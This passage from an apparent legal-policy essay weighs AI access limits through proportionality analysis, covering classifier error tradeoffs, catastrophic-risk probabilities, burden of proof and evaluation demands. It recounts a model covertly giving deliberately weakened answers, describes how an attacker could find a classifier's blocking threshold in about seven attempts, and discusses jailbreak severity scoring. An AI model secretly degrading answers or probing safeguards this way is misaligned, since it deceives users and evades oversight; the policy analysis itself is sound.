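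Another difference is that the tradeoff adds up all lost requests, as cost-benefit analysis does, while Alexy's intensity score reflects how severely a limit restricts a right. Blocking 200 virologists from their main work could therefore count as serious under Alexy's score, even though they send only a tiny share of all requests.

The tradeoff works better for choosing between two settings of a classifier, because Alexy's three scores are too coarse to distinguish blocking 5% from blocking 0.75%. His formula is more useful for judging whether a developer may restrict a whole subject, where the counts are mostly guesses, because it at least requires the judge to state how good the evidence is.

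### The inputs that are missing

The share of harmless requests that a classifier blocks is the easiest of these inputs to measure, but a figure from one group of users may not hold for another. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), researchers set several monitors to flag 1% of one collection of harmless chats. At the same settings, the monitors flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of a second collection. If the narrow classifier's error rate rose by the same factors in real use, it would block 15,000 to 27,000 harmless requests instead of 7,500.

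The share of misuse caught is harder to establish, because it depends on which harmful requests the testers choose. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) describes tests of a filter that scores prompts for harmfulness. Almost none of the plainly harmful prompts in the AdvBench collection got an answer over a wide range of settings, because the filter gave nearly all of them very high scores. For the harmful prompts in another collection, XSTest, the share answered depended much more on the setting. A developer that tested only on AdvBench could conclude that a looser filter was just as safe. Disguised requests from real attackers are probably more like the harmful XSTest prompts than the AdvBench ones.

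The decisive comparison depends on a small difference between two such rates, so it is especially sensitive to error. In a test with 1,000 dangerous requests, the narrow classifier should miss about ten more than the broad one. If the testers used a separate set of requests for each classifier, chance alone could make the observed gap as small as about zero or as large as 20. Testing both classifiers on the same requests would narrow that range. If the true gap were half as large, the threshold of 85,000 would double.

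The number of misuses is also unknown. Anthropic's August announcement about its biology classifier gives no count of attempts. The chance that a missed request leads to an attack is even harder to estimate, and Gasiola and colleagues consider AI-assisted bioweapons one of the events too rare to measure. An estimate based only on observed frequencies would be zero, since such an attack has never happened, but updating a prior estimate would give a chance above zero.

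Companies can exploit this freedom, a practice Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". A company that wants light regulation can rely on observed frequencies and then collect as little data as possible, so that it observes nothing. A developer that wants to restrict access to its model for commercial reasons could do the opposite and use the most pessimistic estimate of misuse.

The value of a harmless request gets the least attention. A dollar is a convenient figure but may be too low, because requests near a classifier's boundary come disproportionately from specialists, for whom an answer may be worth far more. If the extra blocked requests were worth $5 each on average, the broad classifier would have to prevent about $425,000 of expected harm for each additional misuse it stopped to justify blocking them.

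Gasiola and colleagues recommend calculating risk under several interpretations rather than one. In the example, if the true number of misuses could be anywhere from five to 500, the threshold for the broad classifier ranges from about 850,000 harmless requests at five misuses to about 8,500 at 500. A developer that values stopping one misuse at 5,000 harmless requests should choose the narrow classifier throughout that range, and one that values it at a million should choose the broad one. A developer whose value falls between the two thresholds needs a better estimate of the number of misuses before it can defend either choice.

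## Rare catastrophes and the objection that the values cannot be compared

A developer can sometimes choose between two classifiers with only a rough guess at how many people misuse its model. The choice is harder when misuse could cause a pandemic, because the possible harm is so large that a guess about a tiny probability can outweigh every other number in the calculation. Some legal philosophers think better data would not help, because safety and freedom have no common unit of measurement.

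### Learned Hand's formula

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner should have kept someone on board a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank. He reasoned that the owner was negligent if the burden of the precaution (B) was smaller than the probability of an accident (P) times the loss it would cause (L):

B < P × L

Three years later Hand applied the same idea to speech. A jury had convicted eleven leaders of the American Communist Party of conspiring to advocate overthrowing the government by force. Hand wrote that courts must ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justifies the restriction on speech needed to avoid the danger. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions in *Dennis v. United States* (1951), and four of the six justices in the majority adopted Hand's wording.

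Those four justices did very little discounting. Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote that even an attempted revolution "doomed from the outset" was bad enough for Congress to prevent, so the probability of success was not the criterion. The party leaders had not attempted a revolution between 1945 and 1948, the period the charges covered. Vinson relied on the party's discipline, uprisings in other countries and the tense state of the world. If the danger is the fall of the government and nobody has to estimate its likelihood, the government will nearly always win.

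In the commentary *Dennis v. United States*, Fornieri credits the two dissenters, Hugo Black and William O. Douglas, with lasting insight into how people trade liberty for temporary safety in times of panic. Hand himself may have disliked the rule. University of Baltimore notes on the case suggest that he felt bound by Supreme Court precedent but privately still preferred the more protective approach he had taken in an earlier case.

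The Supreme Court later moved away from the formula without formally overruling *Dennis*. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state may punish people for advocating violence only if they aim to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to produce it, so it can no longer punish advocacy that poses only a remote danger, even a very grave one.

A government could defend almost any block on biology questions under the *Dennis* approach by citing the risk of a pandemic, but hardly any under *Brandenburg*, since years of laboratory work may separate an answer about viral proteins from an attack. *Brandenburg* concerns advocacy, though, and a court might not apply it to technical help. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Dennis v. United States*, Judge Learned Hand asked how long a government that has discovered a conspiracy must wait before it acts. With AI there is usually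 no known conspiracy, only a large number of users, one of whom might be dangerous. But losing some answers also burdens those users less than the five-year prison sentences that most of the Communist Party leaders in *Dennis* received.

### A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths

Suppose that open access to a model adds a one-in-a-million chance each year of a pandemic that kills a million people. The expected toll is one death a year (0.000001 × 1,000,000). Suppose also that a limit would eliminate this risk but cost legitimate users $50 million a year, and that the government values preventing a death at $10 million. The table shows what happens if the probability estimate is too low or too high by a factor of a thousand.

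| Added chance of the pandemic per year | Expected deaths per year | Value of preventing them | Compared with the $50 million burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | $10 billion | 200 times as large |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | $10 million | A fifth as large |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 | $10,000 | A five-thousandth as large |

The limit breaks even at a chance of one in 200,000, but an estimate of the actual chance could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, proposes estimating the risk of human extinction from AI by splitting it into parts with some historical precedent and multiplying their probabilities. For a pandemic, the parts might be the chances that someone tries to start one, that the model makes the difference between failure and success, and that the virus spreads. If the highest plausible value for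 each part is ten times the lowest, the highest estimate of the overall risk is a thousand times the lowest.

Averaging the estimates doesn't solve the problem. An official might be 99% sure that the true chance is one in a million but give a 1% probability to one in 1,000. The average is about 11 in a million, or 11 expected deaths, valued at $110 million. The limit now passes, although the official is almost certain that it shouldn't. The result depends mostly on the probability the official gives to the most alarming estimate.

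### Whether tiny probabilities should decide

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an extreme version of this problem in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a huge reward. However unlikely Pascal thinks this is, the mugger can name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than refusing. Similarly, an official who wants to restrict a model could answer every doubt about the probability of a disaster by imagining a worse disaster.

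One reply is to treat very small probabilities as zero. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon suggested a cut-off of about one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because men of that age ignore this risk. But people can get under any cut-off by dividing a risk into smaller ones. If 1,000 developers each create a one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic, each risk is far below Buffon's cut-off, but the combined chance is about one in 1,000. A cut-off for AI would therefore have to apply to the combined risk from all comparable models, not to single models, let alone single requests.

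The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that it is also hard to reject small probabilities consistently. Suppose someone can save one life for certain, or switch to a plan that is 99% as likely to succeed and saves ten times as many people. The second plan seems better. But if they accept about 1,400 such offers in a row, their chance of saving anyone falls below one in a million. To avoid this, they must at some point turn down a tenfold gain because of a 1% drop in the chance of success.

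However, the paradox requires almost unlimited stakes. With about eight billion people alive, the offers run out of people to save after nine steps, when the chance of success is still 91%. If only living people count, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing everyone comes to 0.008 expected deaths, worth $80,000 at the value used above. So nobody can justify an expensive limit just by imagining a worse disaster, unless they also count the many future generations who might live.

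A small probability can still be a good reason to act. US environmental regulators have long used a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer as a benchmark. They usually base such estimates on data about doses and exposure, whereas a one-in-a-million estimate for an AI-assisted pandemic may mean little more than "very unlikely".

### Precaution on both sides

The precautionary principle is meant for risks that nobody can measure well. In its strongest form, it requires regulators to restrict an activity unless its proponents can show that it is safe. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) rejects this version because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so the principle forbids them all. It would forbid releasing a model that might help someone design a virus, and also withholding that model, since it might help someone design the vaccine.

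Sunstein does support a narrower rule. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends precautions against the worst case where a catastrophe is possible, because people sometimes underestimate the expected loss, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and sometimes nobody can assign a probability. For irreversible harms, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends paying to keep the option of preventing the harm later. An AI developer keeps that option when it offers a model through its own servers instead of publishing the weights, because it can withdraw access but can't recall copies. Most users lose little by this, so it is a much milder precaution than keeping the model from everyone.

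When probabilities are unknown, some theorists recommend the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, borrows the philosopher John Rawls's three conditions for using the rule: people cannot assign probabilities, they care little about what they could gain by taking the risk, and the risky option could end in an outcome they can hardly accept. The second condition seldom holds in practice. Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst cases of AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and money. A block on instructions for making a virus more contagious comes fairly close to meeting all three conditions, because few people need the answer, but a block on biology as a whole does not.

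Tokson is more willing to use maximin for AI. He cites a survey in which most AI experts put the chance of human extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. He is replying to the newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, which argues that the state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Tokson objects that this principle would invalidate a great many existing laws. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) goes further and argues that the right to life already obliges states to regulate AI as a precaution. But both works are mainly about AI that humans can't control, not about people misusing a model. A duty to act also doesn't determine whether a government should restrict virology questions or require DNA suppliers to screen their orders.

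Maximin gives no clear answer if a limit could itself contribute to a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a natural pandemic that kills a million people, or an expected 20,000 deaths a year. If full access to a model would let scientists reduce that toll by just 0.01%, withholding it would lead to two more expected deaths a year. If the limit prevents a one-in-a-million annual chance of an AI-assisted pandemic of the same size, it saves only one expected life a year. The benefit to scientists and the attack are both speculative, so anyone who counts one should count the other. A developer can avoid much of the conflict by giving vaccine researchers access through a trusted access programme, provided it admits the right ones.

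### Stronger evidence for heavier limits

EU law requires precautionary measures to be proportionate, like other measures. In a 2000 communication, the European Commission said that precautionary measures must fit the level of protection the authorities have chosen, must not discriminate, and must be consistent with how the authorities treat similar risks. The authorities should not aim for zero risk, and they must examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and review the measures when new evidence arrives.

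In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance upheld a ban on the antibiotic virginiamycin as an additive in animal feed. The EU had banned it because bacteria in the animals might become resistant and pass that resistance on to bacteria that infect humans, although the EU's own scientific committee had seen no immediate danger. The court accepted that authorities need not wait until a risk is fully apparent, but said they may not act on a purely hypothetical one. It also described cost-benefit analysis as one form that proportionality takes when authorities manage risks.

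A limit on virology questions would probably meet the *Pfizer* standard, because developers have tested what their models can do and have found scientists using them for worrying projects. A government that said only that a future model might help with some unknown weapon would be relying on conjecture.

Alexy's second law of balancing, that a heavier interference needs more certain evidence, leads to a similar result. The law follows from the scores in his weight formula. If the threatened harm is serious and the abstract weights are equal, a serious interference needs premises that are certain, a moderate one needs plausible premises, and a light one needs only premises that aren't evidently false. Each of these combinations is a tie, in which Alexy leaves the legislature free to act, but with weaker evidence the measure fails.

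The premise can be that a catastrophe has a certain probability of happening. If that probability is well measured, the premise can be certain even when the chance is one in a million, whereas a guess of 10% may be a weak premise. A defender of wide limits could object that nobody will have certain evidence about an unprecedented attack until it has happened. That is a good argument for letting a government or a developer start with a light limit on weak evidence, but not with the heaviest one.

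Alexy's law can't determine whether a well-measured one-in-a-million chance is large enough to justify a limit. Regulators can use what Sunstein calls breakeven analysis to decide that. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie anywhere between $150 million and $5 billion, they should adopt it even if they can't say which figure is likely. In the pandemic example, the benefits run from $10,000 to $10 billion, so the analysis doesn't settle whether a limit costing $50 million is justified. A developer usually can't make the probability more certain, but it can often make the limit less burdensome. If it can get the same protection for $500,000, the limit breaks even when the chance of a pandemic is one in 20 million instead of one in 200,000, so a one-in-a-million chance easily justifies it.

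### Comparing things without a common unit

All these calculations assign a value to both lives and lost answers. In 1988 Justice Antonin Scalia complained that weighing a state's interests against burdens on trade was like judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". The legal philosopher Stavros Tsakyrakis extends the complaint to human rights in *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?*, which calls the proportionality test a misguided quest for precision and objectivity. His later essay *Total Freedom* argues that judges rely on the test because it eases their worries about their own legitimacy.

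Tsakyrakis also rejects the idea that people start with a freedom to do whatever they want, which the state then has to justify limiting. Kyritsis notes that the legal scholar Kai Möller defends something close to that idea, a "right to everything". On Möller's view, anyone who wants an answer that an AI blocks is owed a justification, even a novelist who is merely curious about smallpox. Tsakyrakis would probably first ask for a moral reason why the access matters, such as that the state is treating a group of scientists as suspects.

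Habermas objects that balancing turns rights into ordinary policy goals. Alexy (2003), in *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality*, quotes his warning that a "fire wall" collapses if any policy argument can outweigh a right. Habermas adds that a judge who weighs values can reach a more or less adequate result, but not a right or wrong one. *Dennis* is a good example of what he fears. Under his view, a government could not restrict what people may learn from AI just because the total benefits of restriction seemed larger.

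Alexy's best counterexample is the *Lüth* case, which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court decided in 1958. Erich Lüth had called for a boycott of new films by Veit Harlan, who had directed the Nazi propaganda film *Jud Süß*. A Hamburg court considered the boycott contrary to public policy, so it applied the civil code as a plain rule and ordered Lüth to stop. The Constitutional Court weighed free expression against the interests behind the rule and found for Lüth, so balancing protected a right that applying the rule had not protected.

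Alexy also argues that judges can make rational comparisons without a common unit. They ask how much harm would result if the state dropped the measure. If that harm would be less intense than the measure's interference with a right, the measure is disproportionate. The philosopher Ruth Chang makes a related point about art. No unit measures both music and painting, but Mozart was clearly a greater artist than a painter with no talent. Similarly, a government can judge without a common unit that it shouldn't take a general-purpose model away from everyone to stop it from giving a few people bad cooking advice.

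Barak proposes social importance as the common measure. He would have judges compare the importance of the extra benefit with the importance of preventing the extra harm to the right, rather than security in general with freedom in general. The focus on extra benefit helps with AI limits, even if, as a critic could say, "social importance" only renames the problem. The choice is usually between two safeguards, and the difference between them is easier to judge than the value of science or safety as a whole.

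In *Proportionality: Challenging the Critics*, Möller (2012) replies that critics often attack one judge's decision or one scholar's theory and then reject the whole test. He points out that nobody gives up the concept of justice because Robert Nozick's theory of it is unconvincing. In a later reply to another critic, he describes balancing as a form of moral reasoning that needs no common scale. This answers the objection that the values can't be compared, but it leaves the test much less precise than promised. A judge who reviewed a virology block in this way would have to explain why virologists should bear the loss, and another judge could reasonably disagree.

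### Rights as barriers

Critics who reject balancing can treat rights as barriers that the state may almost never cross. Ronald Dworkin called rights "trumps" over the general welfare. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court treated human dignity this way when it struck down a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked planes. The judges held that the state may not use innocent people as a means of saving others, so they didn't compare the number of passengers with the number of people on the ground.

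If a barrier of this kind protected access to information, a government could not block virology questions to prevent an unlikely pandemic, but without one it could block them for almost any reason. The outcome would then depend on how a court classified a chatbot's answer, which American courts haven't settled. Many people who favour barriers make an exception for catastrophes, but they then need to say how likely a catastrophe must be, which brings back the problem of tiny probabilities.

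The people a limit protects have rights too. Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, propose building AI systems that predict which of their plans might violate a negative right, such as the right not to be killed, and drop those plans before acting. They leave out positive rights, which entitle people to receive something, because they consider those the state's responsibility. The rule is clear for an AI agent that might hurt someone directly, but less clear for a virology question, because almost any useful answer carries some tiny chance of contributing to a death. The developer would have to choose a cut-off, and to choose sensibly it would have to consider what legitimate users lose.

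### What the test can rule out without a number

*How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones* discusses another alternative, keeping the earlier steps of the test and dropping balancing. Those steps hold up well against both challenges because they don't require weighing safety against freedom. Alexy gives the example of a German law that made people pass a shooting test to get a falconry licence. Falconers don't hunt with guns, so the Constitutional Court could strike down the requirement without deciding how much safety is worth. Under the necessity step, a court can reject a refusal if a fallback to a freely available model would protect just as well, however likely or terrible the attack might be. This works only if the alternative doesn't harm some third interest. If it requires reading everyone's messages, for example, someone still has to weigh the loss of privacy.

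Without any balancing, however, a government could close a whole field of science to reduce a risk very slightly, as long as no narrower measure reduced it as much. The legal scholar Ralf Poscher suggests prohibiting only gross disproportion, or guaranteeing a minimum of each right. A guaranteed minimum is too weak for AI limits, because nearly all of them leave people with some model to use. Alexy objects that it would also allow a serious restriction for a trivial reason. A ban on gross disproportion avoids this and seems the best form of the last step when a catastrophe is possible but nobody can estimate its probability.

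This version of the test, combined with the rule that heavier limits need stronger evidence, can reject many limits. A government fails the test if it blocks a subject because of a danger it has no evidence for, or if it counts speculative attacks but ignores equally speculative cures. A developer fails the test if it withholds a model from everyone when the model adds almost nothing to what a textbook offers.

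The test does not settle whether to block AI help with advanced virology when the pandemic risk is plausible but unmeasured, no narrower filter is equally safe, and virologists would lose a good deal but not everything. One government could impose the block and another could refuse to, and both decisions would be consistent with the test.

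## Proof, reasons and review

When nobody knows whether a narrower filter would protect as well as a government's block on virology questions, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. The block stays if virologists must show that the filter would work, but not if the government must show that the filter would fail.

### Who must prove that a narrower limit would fail

In Canadian rights cases, as in most civil cases, the side with the burden of proof must show that its claim is more likely true than false. Under that standard, the burden matters only if the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. If a judge sees a 60% chance that a narrower filter would fail, the government wins on that point whichever side has the burden.

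The burden of proof matters much more under a stricter standard. American judges sometimes require "clear and convincing" evidence. If that means about 75% certainty, whichever side has the burden loses when the chance that the filter would fail is between 25% and 75%. Many honest estimates about AI misuse probably fall in that range.

*Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004) shows how the burden of proof works in an American free speech case. Congress had made it a crime for commercial websites to show material harmful to children unless they checked visitors' ages. Opponents suggested that parents could install filtering software instead. Five of the nine Supreme Court justices kept the law on hold because the government had not shown that filters would be less effective. The government only has to rebut the plausible alternatives its opponents propose.

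The justices also worried that the evidence about filters was five years old, and let both sides update it. Evidence about AI goes out of date faster. Anthropic replaced Fable 5's biology classifier 59 days after launch, probably sooner than a court could have heard a challenge to the original.

Judges demand less proof when a government invokes national security. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, an American group wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the US government lists as a terrorist organisation, to settle disputes peacefully through international law. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted the view of Congress and the State Department that even this help could free up resources for violence or make the party look legitimate. He wrote that the government "is not required to conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle". Justice Stephen Breyer and two other dissenters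 objected that the government had offered almost no evidence that the lessons would lead to violence.

A government that restricts an AI model would make two kinds of claim. It might say that a hostile state wants help with a virus, a claim that rests on intelligence judges are badly placed to question. It might also say that a narrower filter would miss dangerous requests, which anyone can check by running both filters on the same questions. The reasons for deference in *Holder* apply to the first claim but hardly to the second. The government could reply that deciding which questions are dangerous is itself a security judgement, but a judge could accept the government's list of questions and still ask for the test results.

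Mougán and colleagues explain that EU judges give regulators some discretion in complex technical assessments that a court could not do better. They cite a 1991 case in which a university in Munich wanted to import a Japanese electron microscope without paying duty. The European Commission refused because it considered a European microscope equivalent. The Court of Justice accepted that the Commission needed discretion in such matters, but said this made fair procedure even more important. It annulled the decision because the Commission's experts lacked the right knowledge, nobody had heard the university's side, and the reasons were inadequate. Under this approach, a regulator could reject a narrower AI filter if it consulted people who understand classifiers, listened to the developer and explained its decision.

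### When only the developer can test the model

When a developer challenges an order limiting access to its model, it holds most of the evidence and can choose which results to show. The government can't prove much without using the model itself. Making the developer prove that the model is safe would still be unfair, because nobody can prove that a model will never help an attacker. It would be better to keep the burden of proof on the government but require the developer to hand over its tests and give officials access to the model. If the developer refuses, a judge could assume that the missing results are unfavourable.

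Anthropic has offered some of this voluntarily. After the June 2026 suspension, it promised to give designated government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to assign technical staff to help with the tests. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extremely strong.

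If the developer imposed the limit itself, it has the evidence needed to defend the limit and a reason to do so. A virologist whom Fable refuses can't test a different classifier. The developer should therefore have to show, at least to an outside reviewer, that a narrower limit would protect less well.

In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other campaign groups told Senate leaders that neither lawmakers nor the public have "any meaningful insight" into what advanced models can do, and asked for mandatory independent evaluations (ARI 2026). This slightly overstates the problem, since Britain's AI Security Institute and others have published tests of these models. But outsiders usually need a developer's cooperation to test a model before its release or without its safeguards.

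The White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Auditors who depend on developers for work have a reason to avoid upsetting them. Auditors who assess access limits should also have to report how many harmless requests the safeguards block, because checking only for danger would favour the broadest limit.

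### How much testing a regulator may demand

Testing costs money and can interfere with a company's business, so under EU law a demand for tests must itself be proportionate. Mougán and colleagues worked out what this means after workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office.

A required test is suitable if it gives the regulator enough information about the risk. It should resemble real conditions, detect meaningful changes in a model's performance, measure abilities relevant to that risk, and meet scientific standards. A test is of little use if every model passes it or if it is so hard that every model fails.

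A test is necessary if no other test is at least as informative and less burdensome. The burden includes staff time, computing power and intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of the model. Comparing tests is difficult because one may be more realistic and another more reliable. If these differences are negligible for the risk at hand, only the least burdensome test counts as necessary.

Balancing then determines how much information is worth demanding. Mougán and colleagues would consider the probability and severity of the harm, the confidence in those estimates, the company's size, and whether the company caused its own difficulties. A developer whose design choices made testing expensive would have a weaker complaint about the expense.

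They apply this to the danger that someone uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. Three existing tests offer different levels of information:

| Test | What it involves | What the result shows | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | The model gets code with planted flaws and is pointed to the relevant part | Failure is informative, success is only a weak sign of danger | Low |
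| BountyBench | Varied tasks in conditions closer to those of security experts | How far the model gets and where it fails | Substantial setup |
| CyberGym | A larger and more varied set of flaws, with no such simplification | The most reliable evidence of the three | Apparently the highest |

All three tests can be necessary, because each is the cheapest way to get some level of information. Mougán and colleagues suggest that a regulator might start with the cheapest test and require a harder one only if the results or other signs point to a higher risk. Suppose the tests cost $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million per model, and the regulator has 20 models to check. If all 20 take the first test, five need the second and two need the third, the total is $2.7 million. Giving every model the third test would cost $20 million.

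The approach saves little effort on the strongest models. Mythos 5.1 can already write working exploits for known Firefox flaws in almost every trial, so a regulator would learn nothing new from a simple screening test. A model's failure on the screening test is also reassuring only if the testers got the model to do its best. For the models that matter most, the useful part of the proposal is its rule to keep testing until there is enough confidence in the risk estimate. Mougán and colleagues give that goal considerable weight because EU law also requires precaution. They don't say how much confidence is enough, and they accept that deciding this requires a value judgement informed by science.

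### Fable 5's hidden limits

Even a well-tested limit is hard to challenge if users don't know it exists. Fable 5 launched with hidden limits on its help with frontier AI development. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) explains that Anthropic had disclosed them in one paragraph of a 319-page document. A user who asked for help with the infrastructure for training large models could receive a deliberately weakened answer that looked like the best the model could produce.

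AI researchers, including some who usually side with Anthropic, protested within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolistic behaviour. By the next day Anthropic had agreed to show users when the limits applied, and a spokesperson apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

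Anthropic had estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. But the secrecy affected other users too, because anyone who got a poor answer to a technical question had to wonder whether it was deliberate. Users who received a weakened answer did not know to switch to another model, and might have spent days building on bad advice. A scientist comparing models could have published wrong results based on weakened answers.

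Anderljung and Hazell argue for secrecy by comparison with a speed camera, which works less well if drivers know where it is. The argument is somewhat persuasive here. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and an attacker can word a request to get any score. If the attacker can see whether each request was blocked, they can find the threshold in about seven attempts, because each attempt halves the remaining range. Hiding whether a request was blocked makes this much harder, and could also leave the attacker with instructions that don't work.

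However, drivers know the speed limit and get a ticket if the camera catches them. Only the camera's location is secret. The comparison therefore supports hiding the detection method, but not the rule or the fact that the developer has applied it. A developer can also watch for people who send many slightly different versions of a blocked request, which makes searching for the threshold riskier.

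Visible limits can still block harmless requests. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers. Briefly hiding a limit could also be justified during an investigation of one suspicious account, if an immediate warning would let the user escape. American wiretap law similarly allows surveillance without advance warning, but the judge must normally notify the target within 90 days after it ends. This reasoning does not justify a hidden limit on everyone who asks about AI development.

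Anthropic has published a detailed list of the hacking requests that Fable 5's classifiers were meant to block. The company prohibited ransomware and other malware for everyone. It also blocked penetration testing, where professionals attack a system with its owner's permission, until it had better ways to limit access to people it trusts. It meant to allow debugging and the repair of known flaws. Low-risk work such as scanning public systems fell between these categories, and Anthropic admitted that it still blocked a large fraction of such requests as a safety margin.

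A security researcher could read the list and know fairly well what to expect, except when searching for vulnerabilities. Anthropic allowed that only if other widely available models could find the same vulnerabilities, which a researcher can't know before finding them. The rule made sense as a measure of marginal risk, but it failed the legal requirement that people be able to tell in advance what is forbidden. In September, Anthropic decided to let Fable 5.1 search all source code for vulnerabilities, which is a much easier rule to follow.

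### Secret evidence

Governments sometimes refuse to explain a restriction because the explanation would reveal what their intelligence services know. EU judges have dealt with this mainly in immigration cases. In *ZZ* (2013), Britain had refused entry on security grounds to a man with French and Algerian nationality, relying partly on evidence it would not show him. The Court of Justice held that the state must tell such a person at least "the essence of the grounds", even if it can keep some of the evidence secret.

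*Bukla (C-26/25)* (Matevžič, 2026) describes how Hungary resisted this rule. Its security agencies gave binding opinions that a foreigner was dangerous, and neither the foreigner nor the immigration office learned why. The government argued that judges could read the secret file. In *GM* (2022), an asylum case, the Court of Justice rejected that argument because a judge's access to the file can't replace the person's chance to respond to it. In *NW and PQ* (2024), it applied the same rule to some residence permits.

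Hungary's supreme court responded in 2025 by having a public prosecutor inspect the file, still without telling the foreigner anything. Matevžič, whose organisation litigates these cases, presents *Bukla* as the latest case to reinforce the right to know and the primacy of EU law over such national rules.

After *GM*, Hungarian agencies that had to disclose their grounds instead issued new opinions in several cases, saying that the person was no longer a risk. Matevžič doesn't claim that the original assessments were false, and an agency might give up a sound case to protect an informant. But these reversals are a good reason to require explanations, because agencies evidently give up some restrictions rather than explain them.

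An AI developer could use the same argument against an order based on classified evidence, although no EU court has applied these rulings to an AI model. The government could say, without revealing the prompt or who discovered it, that a model helps people break into a certain kind of industrial system in a way that public tools don't. That would give the developer something to answer, unlike the US order of June 2026, which came without detailed reasons. In biology, even a short explanation could point attackers to a dangerous idea. The government could then give its reasons only to developer staff with security clearance and publish a vaguer version, though users would have to trust the developer to argue for them.

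US law is less settled on whether courts may rely on secret evidence. In *TikTok v. Garland*, the government gave the Supreme Court classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see. The Court decided the case without that evidence, which Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed, but it did not rule that secret evidence is always unacceptable.

### A scale for deciding when to act

Anthropic has proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks that could help governments and developers explain why they restrict a model. It outlined four criteria on 30 June and later published a fuller draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

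| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

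The scores are added together, but a jailbreak with no capability gain gets a 0 overall, whatever its other scores.

Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. A jailbreak that leads a model to the same flaw today scores 0, because every scanner detects the flaw. The danger from a jailbreak can disappear without any change to the model, so whoever imposes a limit should repeat the scoring as other tools improve.

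Reviewers can raise a jailbreak's calculated severity level, for example if no fix will be ready soon, but they can't lower it. That caution makes sense in the first hours after a discovery. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids, Anthropic promises to start preliminary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

The scale measures only the danger, not how much the response burdens legitimate users. A developer might be able to stop one level 3 jailbreak by retraining a classifier but have to take the model offline to stop another. A high level can therefore justify acting quickly, but it doesn't show that a particular limit is necessary. The score may also depend on who assigns it, because a developer gains from a low score that keeps its model on sale, while an official who fears blame for an attack may prefer a high one.

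### Expiry dates and appeals

A review date is enough for a developer's classifier, but a government's emergency order should expire automatically. Officials can renew the order if the danger remains, but they then have to justify the renewal. Without an expiry date, the developer has to persuade them to reopen their own decision.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representative Lori Trahan, would set expiry dates for restrictions on AI models. Its July 2026 version would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only with a fresh finding. A provisional order followed by a final one could therefore last 135 days. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with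 Fable 5.1 after about three months, so a model could be out of date before the secretary had to justify the restriction again.

Users who are refused access also need a way to complain. The EU's Digital Services Act is a useful example, though it may not cover chatbots. It requires online platforms to give users reasons for removing their content, and to run a free complaints system in which software alone doesn't decide the outcome.

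Suppose a classifier blocks 50,000 harmless requests a month and users complain about 1% of the blocks. At five minutes each, staff could review the 500 complaints in about 42 hours, but many of the users would have found another model before they got a reply. Appeals are more valuable to people when the developer has suspended their account or rejected them from a trusted access programme, because the restriction continues to affect them.

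Published error rates help people who never complain, and they reveal little to attackers. An attacker who learns that a classifier misses 1% of dangerous requests still doesn't know which ones it misses.

### What the EU and US rules require

The EU's AI Act already lets the Commission restrict general-purpose models and gives the companies that provide them procedural protection. The July version of the FRONTIER Act has stronger rules on expiry but a weaker rule on necessity.

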